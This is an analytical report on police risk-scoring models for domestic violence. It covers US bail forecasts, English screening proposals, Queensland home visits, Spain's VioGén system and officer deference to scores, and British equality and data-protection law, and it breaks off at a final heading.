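Berk and Sorenson used police reports on 22,449 people in one American city to predict which of them would injure a partner in a later incident in 2013. In a test on 2,449 people, the model flagged 830, of whom 67 went on to injure a partner, and missed another 77. (The paper gives the share of missed cases as 47 per cent, but its counts give 53 per cent.) If a missed case really is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model's 763 false alarms and 77 missed cases were together as bad as 1,533 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed all 144 cases, which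 is as bad as 1,440 false alarms. A force that held this view would have done better to ignore the model's flags or set a higher threshold.

### Forecasts for bail decisions in 2016

The best-known proposal to base a coercive measure on a domestic violence score came from the same research group. In *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) wanted to help magistrates at arraignment, the hearing soon after an arrest where a defendant hears the charges and may be released.

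The data covered 28,646 arraignments between January 2007 and October 2011 that ended in release, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors use machine-based process to predict domestic violence reoffenses* (2016). The researchers followed each defendant for two years and trained a random forest to predict one of three outcomes: a domestic violence arrest involving injury, one without injury, or no such arrest. The strongest predictors were mostly earlier charges, time in jail and age. The model also used whether the defendant lived in a high-crime ZIP code, according to PhillyVoice. This is a potential proxy, like the postcodes used in a British model.

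Berk and colleagues weighted releasing a dangerous person as a worse error than detaining a harmless one, though their summary does not give the ratio. The model therefore classed people as good risks only on strong evidence. When it predicted no domestic violence arrest, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Police rearrested about 20 per cent of all released defendants for domestic violence, so releasing only the predicted good risks could have cut the rate to about 10 per cent. The researchers estimated that this might prevent well over 1,000 arrests a year.

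The summary does not include the number of people magistrates would have to detain to achieve this, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. About 5,900 defendants a year went free, and police rearrested about 1,190 of them. To prevent 1,000 of those arrests, magistrates would have had to hold about 4,100 people, roughly 3,100 of whom would not have been rearrested for domestic violence. They would have had to hold fewer people if the researchers' estimate includes several arrests of the same person. The calculation also assumes that detainees could not offend during the two years, although many would leave custody sooner.

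PhillyVoice noted that no court had used the forecasts for real decisions. Berk and colleagues left open what should happen to people with high scores. They called detention very expensive and potentially destructive for defendants and their families. They hoped that programmes outside jail and a second forecast with more information would reduce the number of people detained.

### Screening by police history, then by interview

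Using more information before taking a serious step is also the idea behind the two-stage screening that Grogger and colleagues propose. It would start when someone calls the police:

1. The call handler identifies the couple, and the software retrieves their police records for the previous two years.
2. The model predicts whether there will be further violence. If it predicts none, the call gets a low priority.
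3. If it predicts violence, the handler asks more questions and decides between intermediate and high priority.

Grogger and colleagues compare this with breast cancer screening, in which women first have a simple examination and only some go on to have a mammogram. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to more questions.

A good second stage could remove many of the false alarms from the Manchester model that flagged about half of all calls. That model flagged 1,449 calls that were followed by another attack and 7,035 that were not. If an interview kept 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, the force would have 2,421 high-risk calls, of which 1,014, or 42 per cent, would be followed by an attack. No existing interview, including DASH, is known to perform this well.

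A second stage cannot pick up the 468 attacks that the first stage missed. The callers in those cases, many of them probably calling for the first time, might also wait longer for an officer. CEP reports that a 10 per cent longer response time reduces the chance of detecting a crime by 4.6 percentage points. A low score should therefore never delay an emergency response or replace the risk interview, although it could help to order the less urgent calls.

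Domestic abuse specialists could carry out the second stage. In June 2026 the government announced that they would join the 999 control rooms of 12 more forces, bringing the total to 17, according to Police Professional's *Domestic abuse specialists join 12 more force control rooms* (2026). The 12 include Hampshire, Thames Valley and West Yorkshire, which are developing prediction tools. These three forces could test whether a specialist's questions separate true cases from false alarms better than DASH does.

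### Acting before anyone asks for help

When police act on a score alone, neither the victim nor the suspect has asked them to get involved, so they need a stronger justification than when a victim calls them.

#### Police visits in Queensland

*QLD police will use AI to 'predict' domestic violence before it happens* (Douglas and Fitzgerald, 2021) describes Queensland's plan to score known perpetrators and visit the high-risk ones at home before violence escalated. Route Fifty's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* quotes earlier reporting that officers would be "proactively knocking on doors without any call for service". The pandemic delayed the trial.

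By May 2022 the police had early results, which The Strategist's *AI and policing* (2022) reported. They applied the model only to people they already regarded as high risk and who had at least three domestic violence orders against them. They did not have enough staff to visit every home with a record of domestic violence, so they used the model to help choose which to visit. They said they aimed to "arrest no one", and that perpetrators were more willing to recognise the intervention when it came outside a crisis.

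The Strategist warned that a visit could provoke violence. The police replied that visits had not done so, and reported a 56 per cent fall in incidents in one group of high-risk offenders, with up to 1,156 possible victims. But the article gives no comparison group. Police tend to select people after an unusually bad period, and many would have had fewer incidents afterwards even without a visit. A victim might also stop calling if she thought her partner would blame her for the visit, so recorded incidents could fall while the violence continued.

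Outsiders have had difficulty checking the model. In August 2024 someone asked the police for evaluations of the 2020 and 2021 pilots and a list of the demographic features the model used. The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland (2026) issued a decision on the request almost two years later.

#### Before a first charge in Calgary

In *Before the First Charge*, Wells, Fyie and colleagues (2026) propose acting earlier still. They studied 3,846 men in Calgary, Canada, who received a first criminal charge for violence against a female partner between 2017 and 2023. Before that charge, 53 per cent had been involved in domestic calls that did not lead to charges. These calls became more frequent as the charge approached, and the men averaged more than one in the year before it. Wells and colleagues want police and community services to use such calls to connect men with help.

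The pattern is useful for choosing when to offer help, but it cannot show how many men with such calls would later be violent, because every man in the study was eventually charged. As a rough guide, only 6.7 per cent of first calls in the Manchester data led to a recorded injury or sexual offence within a year, so most men approached after one call would not have committed such an offence. That error rate is acceptable for offering counselling, but not for restricting anyone. This approach also could not have reached the 39 per cent of Calgary men who had no previous police contact.

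#### Disclosures in Bedfordshire

Bedfordshire Police use software from Palantir, an American data company, to find people who may need a warning about a partner's history of abuse. Under Clare's Law, people in England and Wales can ask the police whether a partner has such a history (the "right to ask"), and the police can also tell someone who has not asked (the "right to know"). The chief constable said in The Spectator Australia's *Meet Britain's new RoboCops* (2025) that the software constantly searches the force's databases and that, as soon as it was switched on, it identified 70 people to contact. Officers have to read the case files before they act.

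Tom Watson, a Palantir executive, says in *Tech giant targeted by anti-Israel activists helps to combat domestic abuse* (Shapiro, 2026) that the force has since doubled its right-to-know checks and cut the time for right-to-ask checks by 85 per cent. He says that people always decide whether to disclose. He also says that the company does not do predictive policing, because the software looks for offences that someone has already committed.

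Errors here are easier to find than errors in a risk score, because an officer can check whether an offence is on file. But the officer still has to judge whether the new partner is in danger. A mistaken match between two people's records could lead the police to warn a woman about something her partner never did. The published figures measure how many checks the force makes and how quickly, so they cannot show whether fewer people were hurt.

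### What happens when victims and offenders get help

Some kinds of support are backed by better evidence than the scores that might direct people to them. WEPROTECT gives victims free remote legal help, including with applications for court protection orders, and police refer victims to it through an app. The University of Birmingham's *Rapid response service improves outcomes for domestic abuse survivors and police* describes an independent evaluation in three English police forces between October 2022 and March 2025, with more than 3,300 cases and 220 interviews.

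The strongest evidence came from Sussex, where the eastern half of the county had the service and the western half did not. After the researchers matched victims in the two areas, reported repeat abuse at six months was up to 30 per cent lower among victims police had referred. They estimated savings of £2.2 million to £4.1 million. The 30 per cent figure is the most favourable estimate, and matching cannot fully account for differences between victims who accept a referral and those who do not. The evaluation also found that disabled, neurodiverse and male survivors needed more tailored support.

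WEPROTECT may not need a model. Suppose an assault is 100 times as bad as an unneeded offer of legal help, and the help prevents 30 per cent of assaults. Offering help is then worthwhile when the risk of assault is above 1 ÷ 31, or 3.2 per cent, which is below the average risk of serious harm in Turner and colleagues' partner-violence cases. A force with enough solicitors should offer the service to every victim, and use scores only when there are too few places.

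The most promising English results for offenders come from CARA, a programme for people a model would probably not flag. Low-risk, first-time adult offenders attend two workshops as a condition of a police caution, according to the University of Birmingham. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2025) reports that participants' offending over 12 months was 56 per cent lower than a matched group's in the West Midlands and 41 per cent lower in Hampshire. The West Midlands difference had been 81 per cent at six months, so the effect may fade. The Productivity Institute (2026) puts the cost at about £250 per offender, with benefits of 2.75 times the cost in the West Midlands and 11.1 times in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. These results do not show that the workshops would work for men with high scores. However, a force that spent its whole budget on high-risk cases might have to cut a programme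 that prevents a lot of abuse cheaply.

#### When the flagged suspect is the victim

A high score for a couple does not always identify who is in danger. Officers may record a woman as the suspect because she injured her partner while defending herself. The Manchester study counted later violence by either person. With other police history held equal, further violence was more likely after calls in which the recorded perpetrator was a woman than after those in which he was a man. Some of these women may have been the victims of that later violence. DARAT's whole-incident model also predicts whether either person will be a victim or a suspect again.

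If officers treat such a score as evidence against the recorded suspect, they could arrest the person they should be protecting. The risk is greater where the law leaves them little discretion. Berk and Sorenson note that police in the jurisdiction they studied must arrest someone when a partner-violence incident involves injuries. An arrest also adds to the woman's record, which can raise her score as a suspect next time. Officers should find out who is afraid of whom before they act on a couple's score, and should not arrest anyone without evidence of an offence.

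#### When victims stop calling

Unwanted action can also discourage people from reporting abuse. Ngozi Fulani, who runs a charity for victims of African and Caribbean heritage, told Reuters that DASH may not work for many of them because they distrust the police. Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled by police* reported that Baroness Newlove, then Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, feared software like Bedfordshire's could lead to needless profiling of victims during investigations. Bedfordshire Police said it was not yet using the system for criminal investigations.

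Even a small loss of trust could cancel out the benefit of better predictions. Suppose 180 of a group's 600 victims of serious harm, or 30 per cent, report it. At the rates in Turner and colleagues' study, a model would identify 20 to 30 more of those 180 than officers do. If fear of unrequested visits or child-protection referrals reduced reporting to 26 per cent, the police would lose contact with 24 victims. The police would see only a fall in recorded abuse, so a force that introduces such visits should use surveys to check whether victims are still willing to call.

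## Keeping a person responsible for the decision: Spain's VioGén system

Police forces that use risk scores usually say that an officer makes the final decision. Spain has the longest record of how this works in practice. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a national system, VioGén, to score the risk to women who report a male partner or former partner. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, whose police have their own systems. By January 2025, officers had made more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the order that sets out the current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

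### From interview to protection

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, describes the process under the protocol of 2019:

1. An officer interviews the woman when she makes her report, and opens a case for her and the man she has reported.
2. The officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent.
3. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level.
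4. The officer accepts the level or raises it. The officer cannot lower it.
5. The police provide the protection laid down for that level.
6. An officer reassesses the case at set intervals, or after any new incident, using a second form that concentrates on what has changed.

Police guard the woman 24 hours a day at the extreme risk level, and an officer may escort her at the high level, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

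The table shows the score ranges on the form that officers used before March 2019, the reassessment intervals from the 2019 protocol, and the share of active cases at each level. The 2026 shares were calculated from the counts in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026).

| Risk level | Score | Reassessed within | Active cases, 2021 | Active cases, August 2026 |
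|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | up to 9.4 | none listed | 45.3% | level abolished |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.8% | 83.5% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Eticas criticised the share of cases at the lowest level, 45 per cent, because reporting a violent man is itself dangerous and some women felt that the police had not believed them. But these shares reflect current levels, and many women will have started higher and moved down at a reassessment. The BBC reports that nine or ten women a month receive an extreme grade in Málaga alone. At the end of August 2026, only 21 women in the whole system were at that level. The share of women who get the lowest level on the day they report could therefore be well below 45 per cent.

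### What goes into the score

VioGén's established score is a weighted questionnaire, so anyone with the weights could work it out by hand. On the form used before 2019, a woman with a total of 20 was rated low risk. One more indicator worth 2 points would have raised her rating to medium and halved the time until her next reassessment.

According to González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021) in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, the form covers the violent episode, the man's psychological and social characteristics, the victim's vulnerabilities, children and aggravating circumstances. Its economic item records whether the man has had money or work problems in the previous six months. The personal items about the woman include her mental health and any addiction. VioGén also holds demographic details outside the form. A woman's personal safety plan also depends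 on whether she has children, has a job outside the home or lives with the man.

On the pre-2019 form, experts gave extra weight to 13 indicators on matters such as serious violence, death threats, jealousy, harassment, the woman's wish to leave and her fear of being killed. None of the 13 concerned income, education, place of residence or marital status.

Since 2019 the software has calculated a second score, the H-scale, for the risk of homicide. When this score is high, the police alert the judge and prosecutor. In the developers' study, money or work problems multiplied the odds of homicide by about 6.3, more than any other factor except suicide threats. The scale had a true positive rate of 84 per cent, a false positive rate of 40 per cent and a precision of 19 per cent. These figures imply that about one in ten cases in the study was a homicide. In the first half of 2021 Spain had 21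 partner homicides and 70,723 reports of partner violence. Even if all 21 women had reported, the scale would have flagged about 28,300 cases to find 18 of them. An alert is therefore a reason for a judge to look closely at a case, but it is very weak evidence that a killing is likely.

The developers set the thresholds between levels with three aims: few missed cases at the lowest level, most of the serious cases at medium or above, and numbers at each level that matched the available resources. Because of the third aim, "low risk" partly reflects how many officers there were when the developers set the thresholds, and an officer who reads it as a statement about one woman's danger will be misled. The thresholds are fixed numbers, so a budget cut changes nobody's level until the ministry resets them. Eticas therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that VioGén gives only as many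 extreme scores as the police can afford.

### The machine-learning proposal of 2021

González-Prieto and colleagues, one of whom worked for the state secretariat that runs VioGén, proposed replacing the weights with machine learning. They used 44,463 cases from October 2016 to October 2017 and removed the demographic details to avoid bias. They grouped the women by the number of further reported attacks (none, one or two, or at least three).

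Their best method, called nearest centroid, averages the form answers of the women in each of these groups to make three typical profiles. It then puts each new case in the group with the most similar profile. To compare methods on the group with three or more attacks, the researchers used the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and the true positive rate that is low if either of them is low. Nearest centroid scored 0.14 and the existing VioGén score 0.10. Both results are poor. If each method found half of these women, only about 8 per cent of nearest centroid's high-risk flags would be correct, and about 6 per cent of VioGén's. The researchers had to convert VioGén's five levels into three for the comparison, and they did this in four ways. With two of them, VioGén had the higher F1 averaged over all the groups.

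The researchers expected the police to be wary of a sudden change, so they designed a hybrid that mixes the two methods at random. With the mix set at 10 per cent, a woman rated low by VioGén and one step higher by nearest centroid would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the higher grade. This would introduce the new method gradually, but two women with identical answers could get different protection by chance, and no officer could give either of them a reason for the difference.

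There is no public sign that the ministry adopted the proposal. In 2022, Eticas found no evidence that the ministry was considering it. However, the software company SAS had announced an agreement in December 2020 to bring data analytics into VioGén, and neither side had published the details. In September 2026, officers were still filling in a form with 35 indicators.

### An audit without the data

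Eticas offered the interior ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then carried out its own external study with the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity for survivors. It interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén and two charity representatives, and surveyed seven lawyers. It also analysed public court records on women killed by partners or former partners.

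The interviews are most useful for showing how the form gets filled in. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack during it and went to hospital. Another waited at the station for 12 hours until a different officer came on duty, because the first had called her a liar. About a third never learned their risk level. The charity found the women through its own network, so these percentages do not describe all victims. Still, each of these problems can produce a wrong answer that no later review of the score would reveal.

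The court records covered 126 women who had reported abuse and were then killed by a partner or former partner between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Eticas counted the 71 without a protection order as missed cases and the 55 with one as cases where protection had failed. Of the 100 women with children, 48 had an order, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children.

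The data cannot support that conclusion, because they do not include any VioGén scores. Judges decide on protection orders, and may refuse one to a woman at high risk or grant one to a woman at low risk. The BBC repeated the mistake when it reported that the 71 women had VioGén levels of "negligible" or "medium". The gap between the two groups is 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so it could be due to chance. Eticas' own counts also make a simple explanation harder, since they imply that the women most likely to have an order were those whose children were all adults (18 of 32, or 56 per cent). The result is a good reason to check the real scores, which the ministry could do quickly.

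Martínez, García and colleagues raised a similar concern about women born abroad in another indirect study. They found that these women were heavily over-represented among those killed after making a report between 2015 and 2021, and suggested that VioGén may underestimate their risk. Women born abroad could also be over-represented because they face more danger at every risk level, or are more likely to report. In Eticas' data, foreign and Spanish victims had protection orders about equally often.

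Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads gender violence research at the ministry and helped develop the form, dismissed the audit because Eticas had worked without the system's own records. He told the BBC that nobody can interpret data they have not seen. He also feared that an outside audit could endanger the women on file and compromise VioGén's procedures, and said he had no doubt that police protection substantially lowers the risk of further violence.

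He is right about the limits of the audit, but the ministry created them by keeping the data to itself. Auditors could work on anonymous records inside the ministry, which would address most of the security concern. The claim about protection is also hard to verify because, as González-Prieto and colleagues point out, there is no comparison group of unprotected women.

Some criticism of VioGén's secrecy is inaccurate too. The audit explains the formula, gives the thresholds and says that the statistical model was available, but Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, quotes it as saying that nobody outside can know the formula or the weights. Outsiders do lack the case data, so they cannot test whether the model works equally well for different women.

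### What the 95 per cent figure measures

The audit's best-known figure is that officers keep VioGén's risk level in 95 per cent of cases. It comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, but a 2024 New York Times investigation found about the same rate, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with little human oversight. Sanz Gallardo attributes the figure to anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by the first number one sees, and adds that heavy workloads and the need for standard procedures lead officers to start from the software's recommendation. Eticas also cites a study suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload.

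These explanations are plausible, but a high rate of agreement does not prove them. Officers might keep the risk level because they have thought about the case and agree. The rate also includes every case where the officer thought the level was too high, because the 2019 rule did not let officers lower it. If officers thought 5 per cent of levels were too low and 20 per cent too high, they would raise the 5 per cent and keep the other 95 per cent.

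VioGén's records don't show what officers would have decided without the score, because officers see the software's grade before recording their own. Suppose instead that officers recorded their own grade first in 1,000 cases, and it matched VioGén's in 700. If the final grade matched VioGén's in 950, officers would have given up their own view in 250 of the 300 disagreements, which would be strong evidence of deference. If their own grade had already matched in 940 cases, the same 95 per cent agreement would mostly reflect their own judgement.

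Deferring to the score would not always be a mistake, either. In the English studies, models identified more future victims than officers did, so an officer who accepts an accurate score may be protecting the victim. Whether officers were right to defer depends on what happened in those 250 cases.

### The death of Lina in Benalmádena

In January 2025 a woman named Lina told police in the Spanish town of Benalmádena that her former partner had been threatening her at home and had raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén rated her at medium risk. A specialist court in Málaga refused her request for a restraining order. She died three weeks later, on 9 February, in a fire at her home. Her former partner had allegedly let himself in with his key shortly before the fire started, and police arrested him.

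Because Lina was rated at medium risk, the police had 30 days to follow up, and she died before they were due to contact her. If she had been rated at high risk, they would have had to contact her within a week. Responsibility was also split between the officer who accepted the risk level and the judge who refused an order, and each could point to the other's decision. Another judge at the Málaga court told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women rated at low or negligible risk. The criminologist Juan José Medina says that nobody has systematically studied how the scores affect police and courts.

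Lina's death does not show how often VioGén is wrong, or even that it was wrong about her, because a woman correctly rated at medium risk can still be killed. In August 2026, 16,355 women were rated at that level. If each had a one-in-5,000 chance of being killed within a year, about three would die even if every score were correct. Nor can anyone know whether an earlier visit would have saved Lina. A useful review would examine what she told the officer, which indicators the officer marked, whether the officer considered raising the level, and what the judge saw. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, accepted that something had gone wrong with the assessment but said that the killer was the only guilty party.

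### VioGén 2 and the new risk factors

The government was already replacing the system when Lina went to the police. The new platform, VioGén 2, had been running since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The new protocol took effect at the end of June 2025. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update rather than a response to criticism.

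Most visibly, the software can no longer class a woman as having no appreciable risk, which leaves four risk levels. Officers must also enter more information about the victim, and agencies can share information more easily. The protocol sets criteria for "supervised" cases, which the police keep under special monitoring for a time before closing them. Personal protection plans date from 2019, although some reports list them as new.

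Abolishing the lowest risk level does not by itself protect anyone. About 85 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels in November 2024, and 83.5 per cent were at low risk in August 2026. Most of the women who would once have been at the lowest level are therefore now at low risk, and few are at medium. The change still helps if these women now get the regular reassessment that goes with low risk. It also means that no officer has to tell a frightened woman that the police see no danger.

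On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a new police risk assessment for VioGén 2 with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry has been preparing the assessment after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, but that the next government will have to put it into practice.

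It is better to ask about economic control than about economic problems. A man with a good salary who takes his wife's wages would score nothing on the existing item, because he has no economic problems. In the German *Lizzy* survey, questions about money, messages and surveillance also predicted later violence fairly well without any questions about injuries. But a factor that is common among women who were killed may be just as common among women who were not. The ministry should therefore publish how often each new indicator appears in both groups, and test the new form on later cases before it sets the weights.

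### Recording the officer's view before the score

None of the announced changes would show what an officer thought before seeing the score. West Yorkshire Police plan to have officers make their own assessment first, and Eticas recommends that officers give written reasons both when they keep the score and when they raise it. A procedure that combines the two would run as follows:

1. The officer interviews the victim, fills in the form and reads the answers back to her, so that she can correct them.
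2. The officer records a risk level and the main reason for it. The software then locks this entry.
3. The software displays its score, along with the indicators that contributed most.
4. The officer decides the final level and explains the decision, whether or not it matches the score.
5. A supervisor reviews every case where the final level is below the score, and a random sample of the rest.
6. The log keeps both of the officer's grades, the score, the reasons and any change to the answers, and the force later adds what happened to the victim.

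The log should record changes to the answers, because an officer who is not allowed to lower the risk level can still go back and mark an indicator as absent, which lowers the score without leaving any sign of an override.

VioGén's 7.1 million assessments average about 400,000 a year, so spending five minutes writing reasons for each would take roughly 34,000 hours a year. Most of these are repeat assessments. An average of about 48,000 women entered the system each year, so explaining only the first decision for each woman would take about 4,000 hours a year. Officers could then add reasons at a reassessment only when they change the risk level or depart from the score.

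The log can also show whether officers' overrides identify danger that the score missed. Suppose officers raise 500 of 10,000 low-risk cases to medium, and 6 per cent of those 500 women are attacked again, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The officers have noticed a danger that the score missed, and the difference in underlying risk is probably larger, since the women they moved up also got more protection. If the rate is 2 per cent in both groups, either the officers chose badly or the extra protection worked very well, and the officers' written reasons would help to tell which.

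Training should use these results to show officers who rely on the score too much cases where it was low but the victim's own account pointed to serious danger, and to show officers who distrust it how often they departed from it and were wrong. Some will need both lessons, because a person can follow the score on a busy night and ignore it when a victim seems unconvincing. Eticas cites a press report that 27,000 Spanish officers monitored VioGén cases in 2021 but only 2,000 specialised in gender violence. The 2025 instruction requires everyone with access to personal data in VioGén to pass data-protection training, provide proof that they have passed, and renew it periodically. The ministry could apply the same rule to training in how to question a score.

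### Can an officer afford to lower a score?

There are good reasons to make it difficult for officers to lower a risk rating. A missed victim may die, and the officer who called a woman a liar should not be able to reduce her protection on a hunch. The Basque police, who use their own scale, also let officers raise the rating but not lower it. But this rule leaves protection with women who no longer need it, at least until the next reassessment, while others wait for it.

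Suppose an officer knows of ten women with high scores whose former partners have since moved abroad, and that each now has a 2 per cent risk of attack. If protection prevents 30 per cent of attacks, keeping all ten rated high risk prevents 0.06 attacks on average. Giving the same protection to ten women with a 15 per cent risk would prevent 0.45. Lowering the scores is the better decision, but there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the ten women will be attacked. An officer who lowers ten such scores a year for five years has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the women attacked.

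If the force blames officers whenever an attack follows a lowered score, even a careful officer who lowers scores will probably be blamed eventually, while a colleague who never departs from the software can blame the score. Officers will soon learn to leave scores alone. They would still formally have the power to lower a score, but using it would be too risky, and the force could not honestly say that people make its decisions.

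If a woman is attacked after an officer lowered her risk score, reviewers should judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the officer knew and wrote down at the time. They should apply the same test to an officer who accepted a low score despite a recorded death threat, since accepting a score is also a decision. Requiring a supervisor to agree to each reduction, and reassessing the woman within a week, would limit the damage from a mistake and keep any officer from being solely responsible for the decision. Whether the state owes the victim compensation is a separate legal question.

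A police force can check whether its officers are free to use their judgement. It can count how often the final grade stayed below the score in logged cases where the officer's first grade was below it. It can also look at what happened to officers who lowered a grade before an attack. If officers often start below the score but almost never finish there, or if the force has disciplined officers whose recorded reasons were sound, officers have discretion under the rules but not in practice.

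An officer in Benalmádena also cannot answer for the weights, the thresholds or the 30-day interval, because officers do not choose them. The 2025 instruction makes the head of the interior ministry's Directorate-General for Coordination and Studies responsible for how VioGén 2 works. That official should have to explain publicly why a woman at medium risk can wait a month for the police to contact her again.

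## Legal duties, disclosure and redress

Public officials have to explain a decision only if someone has a legal right to an explanation. People affected by a domestic abuse score have rights under equality, data-protection and human-rights law, but lawmakers wrote most of these rules for other problems. These laws generally help a suspect who faces a formal restriction more than a victim who never received a visit.

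### May they use this record?

British equality law covers nine protected characteristics. The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* lists them as age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race includes nationality and national origin.

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Unless that characteristic is age, a police force cannot justify the treatment by showing that the characteristic predicts violence. If a British force copied the Basque item that adds a point for foreign origin, and that point moved a suspect into a band that brought restrictions, he would have a strong claim. Using sex as an input raises the same problem. In Turner and colleagues' partner-violence model, a male abuser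 scores higher than a female one with the same record. If that difference alone put a man over the threshold for a restriction, the force would need a good legal defence.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a police force applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Most proxies fall into this category. The force has a defence if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, so the dispute will usually be over whether the rule is proportionate. Comparing results with and without a field provides much of the evidence. For example, adding a postcode field might put 60 more suspects from one ethnic group over the threshold and find one more victim. If the force could have found another victim by flagging ten more cases on police history alone, it would struggle to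 justify using the postcode.

#### Marital status and poverty

Marriage and civil partnership is one of the nine protected characteristics in the *Equality Act 2010*, but the protection hardly applies to the police. Section 28 excludes it, along with age for people under 18, from the rules on services and public functions. The Act does cover it at work, but Advance HE's *Marriage and civil partnerships* points out that this protects only people who are married or in a civil partnership, not those who are single, divorced or widowed.

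A British force could therefore raise a divorced woman's score without breaching the Act, unless marital status was a proxy for a characteristic the Act does protect in policing, such as age or religion. She might still have a human-rights claim. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds when a state interferes with other rights, such as private life. In 2018 the Supreme Court relied on that rule when it found in favour of an unmarried mother in Northern Ireland who had been refused a bereavement benefit. However, the state can justify such differences in treatment, so the claim would again depend on how much marital status adds to the prediction.

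Poverty is not a protected characteristic anywhere in the United Kingdom. The nearest equivalent is the socio-economic duty in section 1 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which requires certain public bodies to consider how to reduce inequalities caused by disadvantage when they make "decisions of a strategic nature". The duty has taken effect in Scotland and Wales (Meers 2024, *Enacting the Socio-Economic Duty*). In October 2026 the government said in its response to the *Equality law call for evidence* that it would bring the duty into force. Humanists UK says in *Socio-economic discrimination* that the Act does not apply in Northern Ireland, and calls for an equivalent law there.

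| | Marital status in police decisions | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| England | Not protected by the Equality Act | Duty passed in 2010, still not in force in October 2026 |
| Scotland | Not protected by the Equality Act | Duty on strategic decisions since April 2018 |
| Wales | Not protected by the Equality Act | Duty on strategic decisions since March 2021 |
| Northern Ireland | Public authorities must consider equality of opportunity between people of different marital status | No equivalent duty |

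The *Equality Act 2010*, as it stood in August 2026, includes police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee most forces, in its English list of bodies. The duty could therefore affect a commissioner's decision to fund a model that uses benefit records. It would not give a poor family the right to sue over their score.

#### The duty to look for bias

The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies, before they act, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), in which Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable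 racial or sex bias, although nobody had shown that it did.

The Court of Appeal rejected defences from South Wales Police that a force with a domestic abuse model might also raise. South Wales Police said that officers checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that checking individual matches had given the force no information about possible bias in the software. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty. A lower court had also given the force credit for keeping the system under review while trialling it, but the appeal judges thought that information about bias could matter even more before and during a trial.

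An officer from the force had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. Yet 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent for men, partly because the software kept producing matches with two women whose faces had very generic features. The court's more basic objection was that the officer did not know how many women, or how many people of each ethnicity, the cameras had scanned, because the system deleted the images of people who passed without an alert.

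A police force with a domestic abuse model has no excuse for failing to check the cases the model did not flag, because its files include them. If it checked only the high-risk cases, it would repeat the mistake in South Wales and leave out every victim the model missed.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask who should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination and prove the result. It makes sense to place the first burden on the public body, since a woman cannot calculate an error rate from her own file. But the equality duty covers how a police force reaches a decision, and the force still decides how much weight to give equality. A force could carefully study why its algorithm misses more victims in one group than another and still use it. The only remedy Bridges won was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

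The duty is also in tension with the ICO's advice to West Yorkshire Police about collecting more data on minorities, because the court said that a public body without the relevant information will have a duty to acquire it. The ICO warned that complying with data-protection law does not guarantee compliance with equality law. Recording every victim's ethnicity would do much to satisfy both laws.

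#### Records the police do not need

Data-protection law allows police to use only personal data that is adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose. Without the person's consent, police may use sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, only if the use is strictly necessary and meets further legal conditions.

Data protection law does not class income or marital status as sensitive, so the ordinary test of whether the data is excessive applies. The ICO told West Yorkshire to weigh how much each input contributed to accuracy, and the updated model uses fewer inputs as a result. By the same reasoning, an income record is excessive if it does not measurably improve on predictions from a good police history, even though equality law does not protect poverty.

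### May a machine decide?

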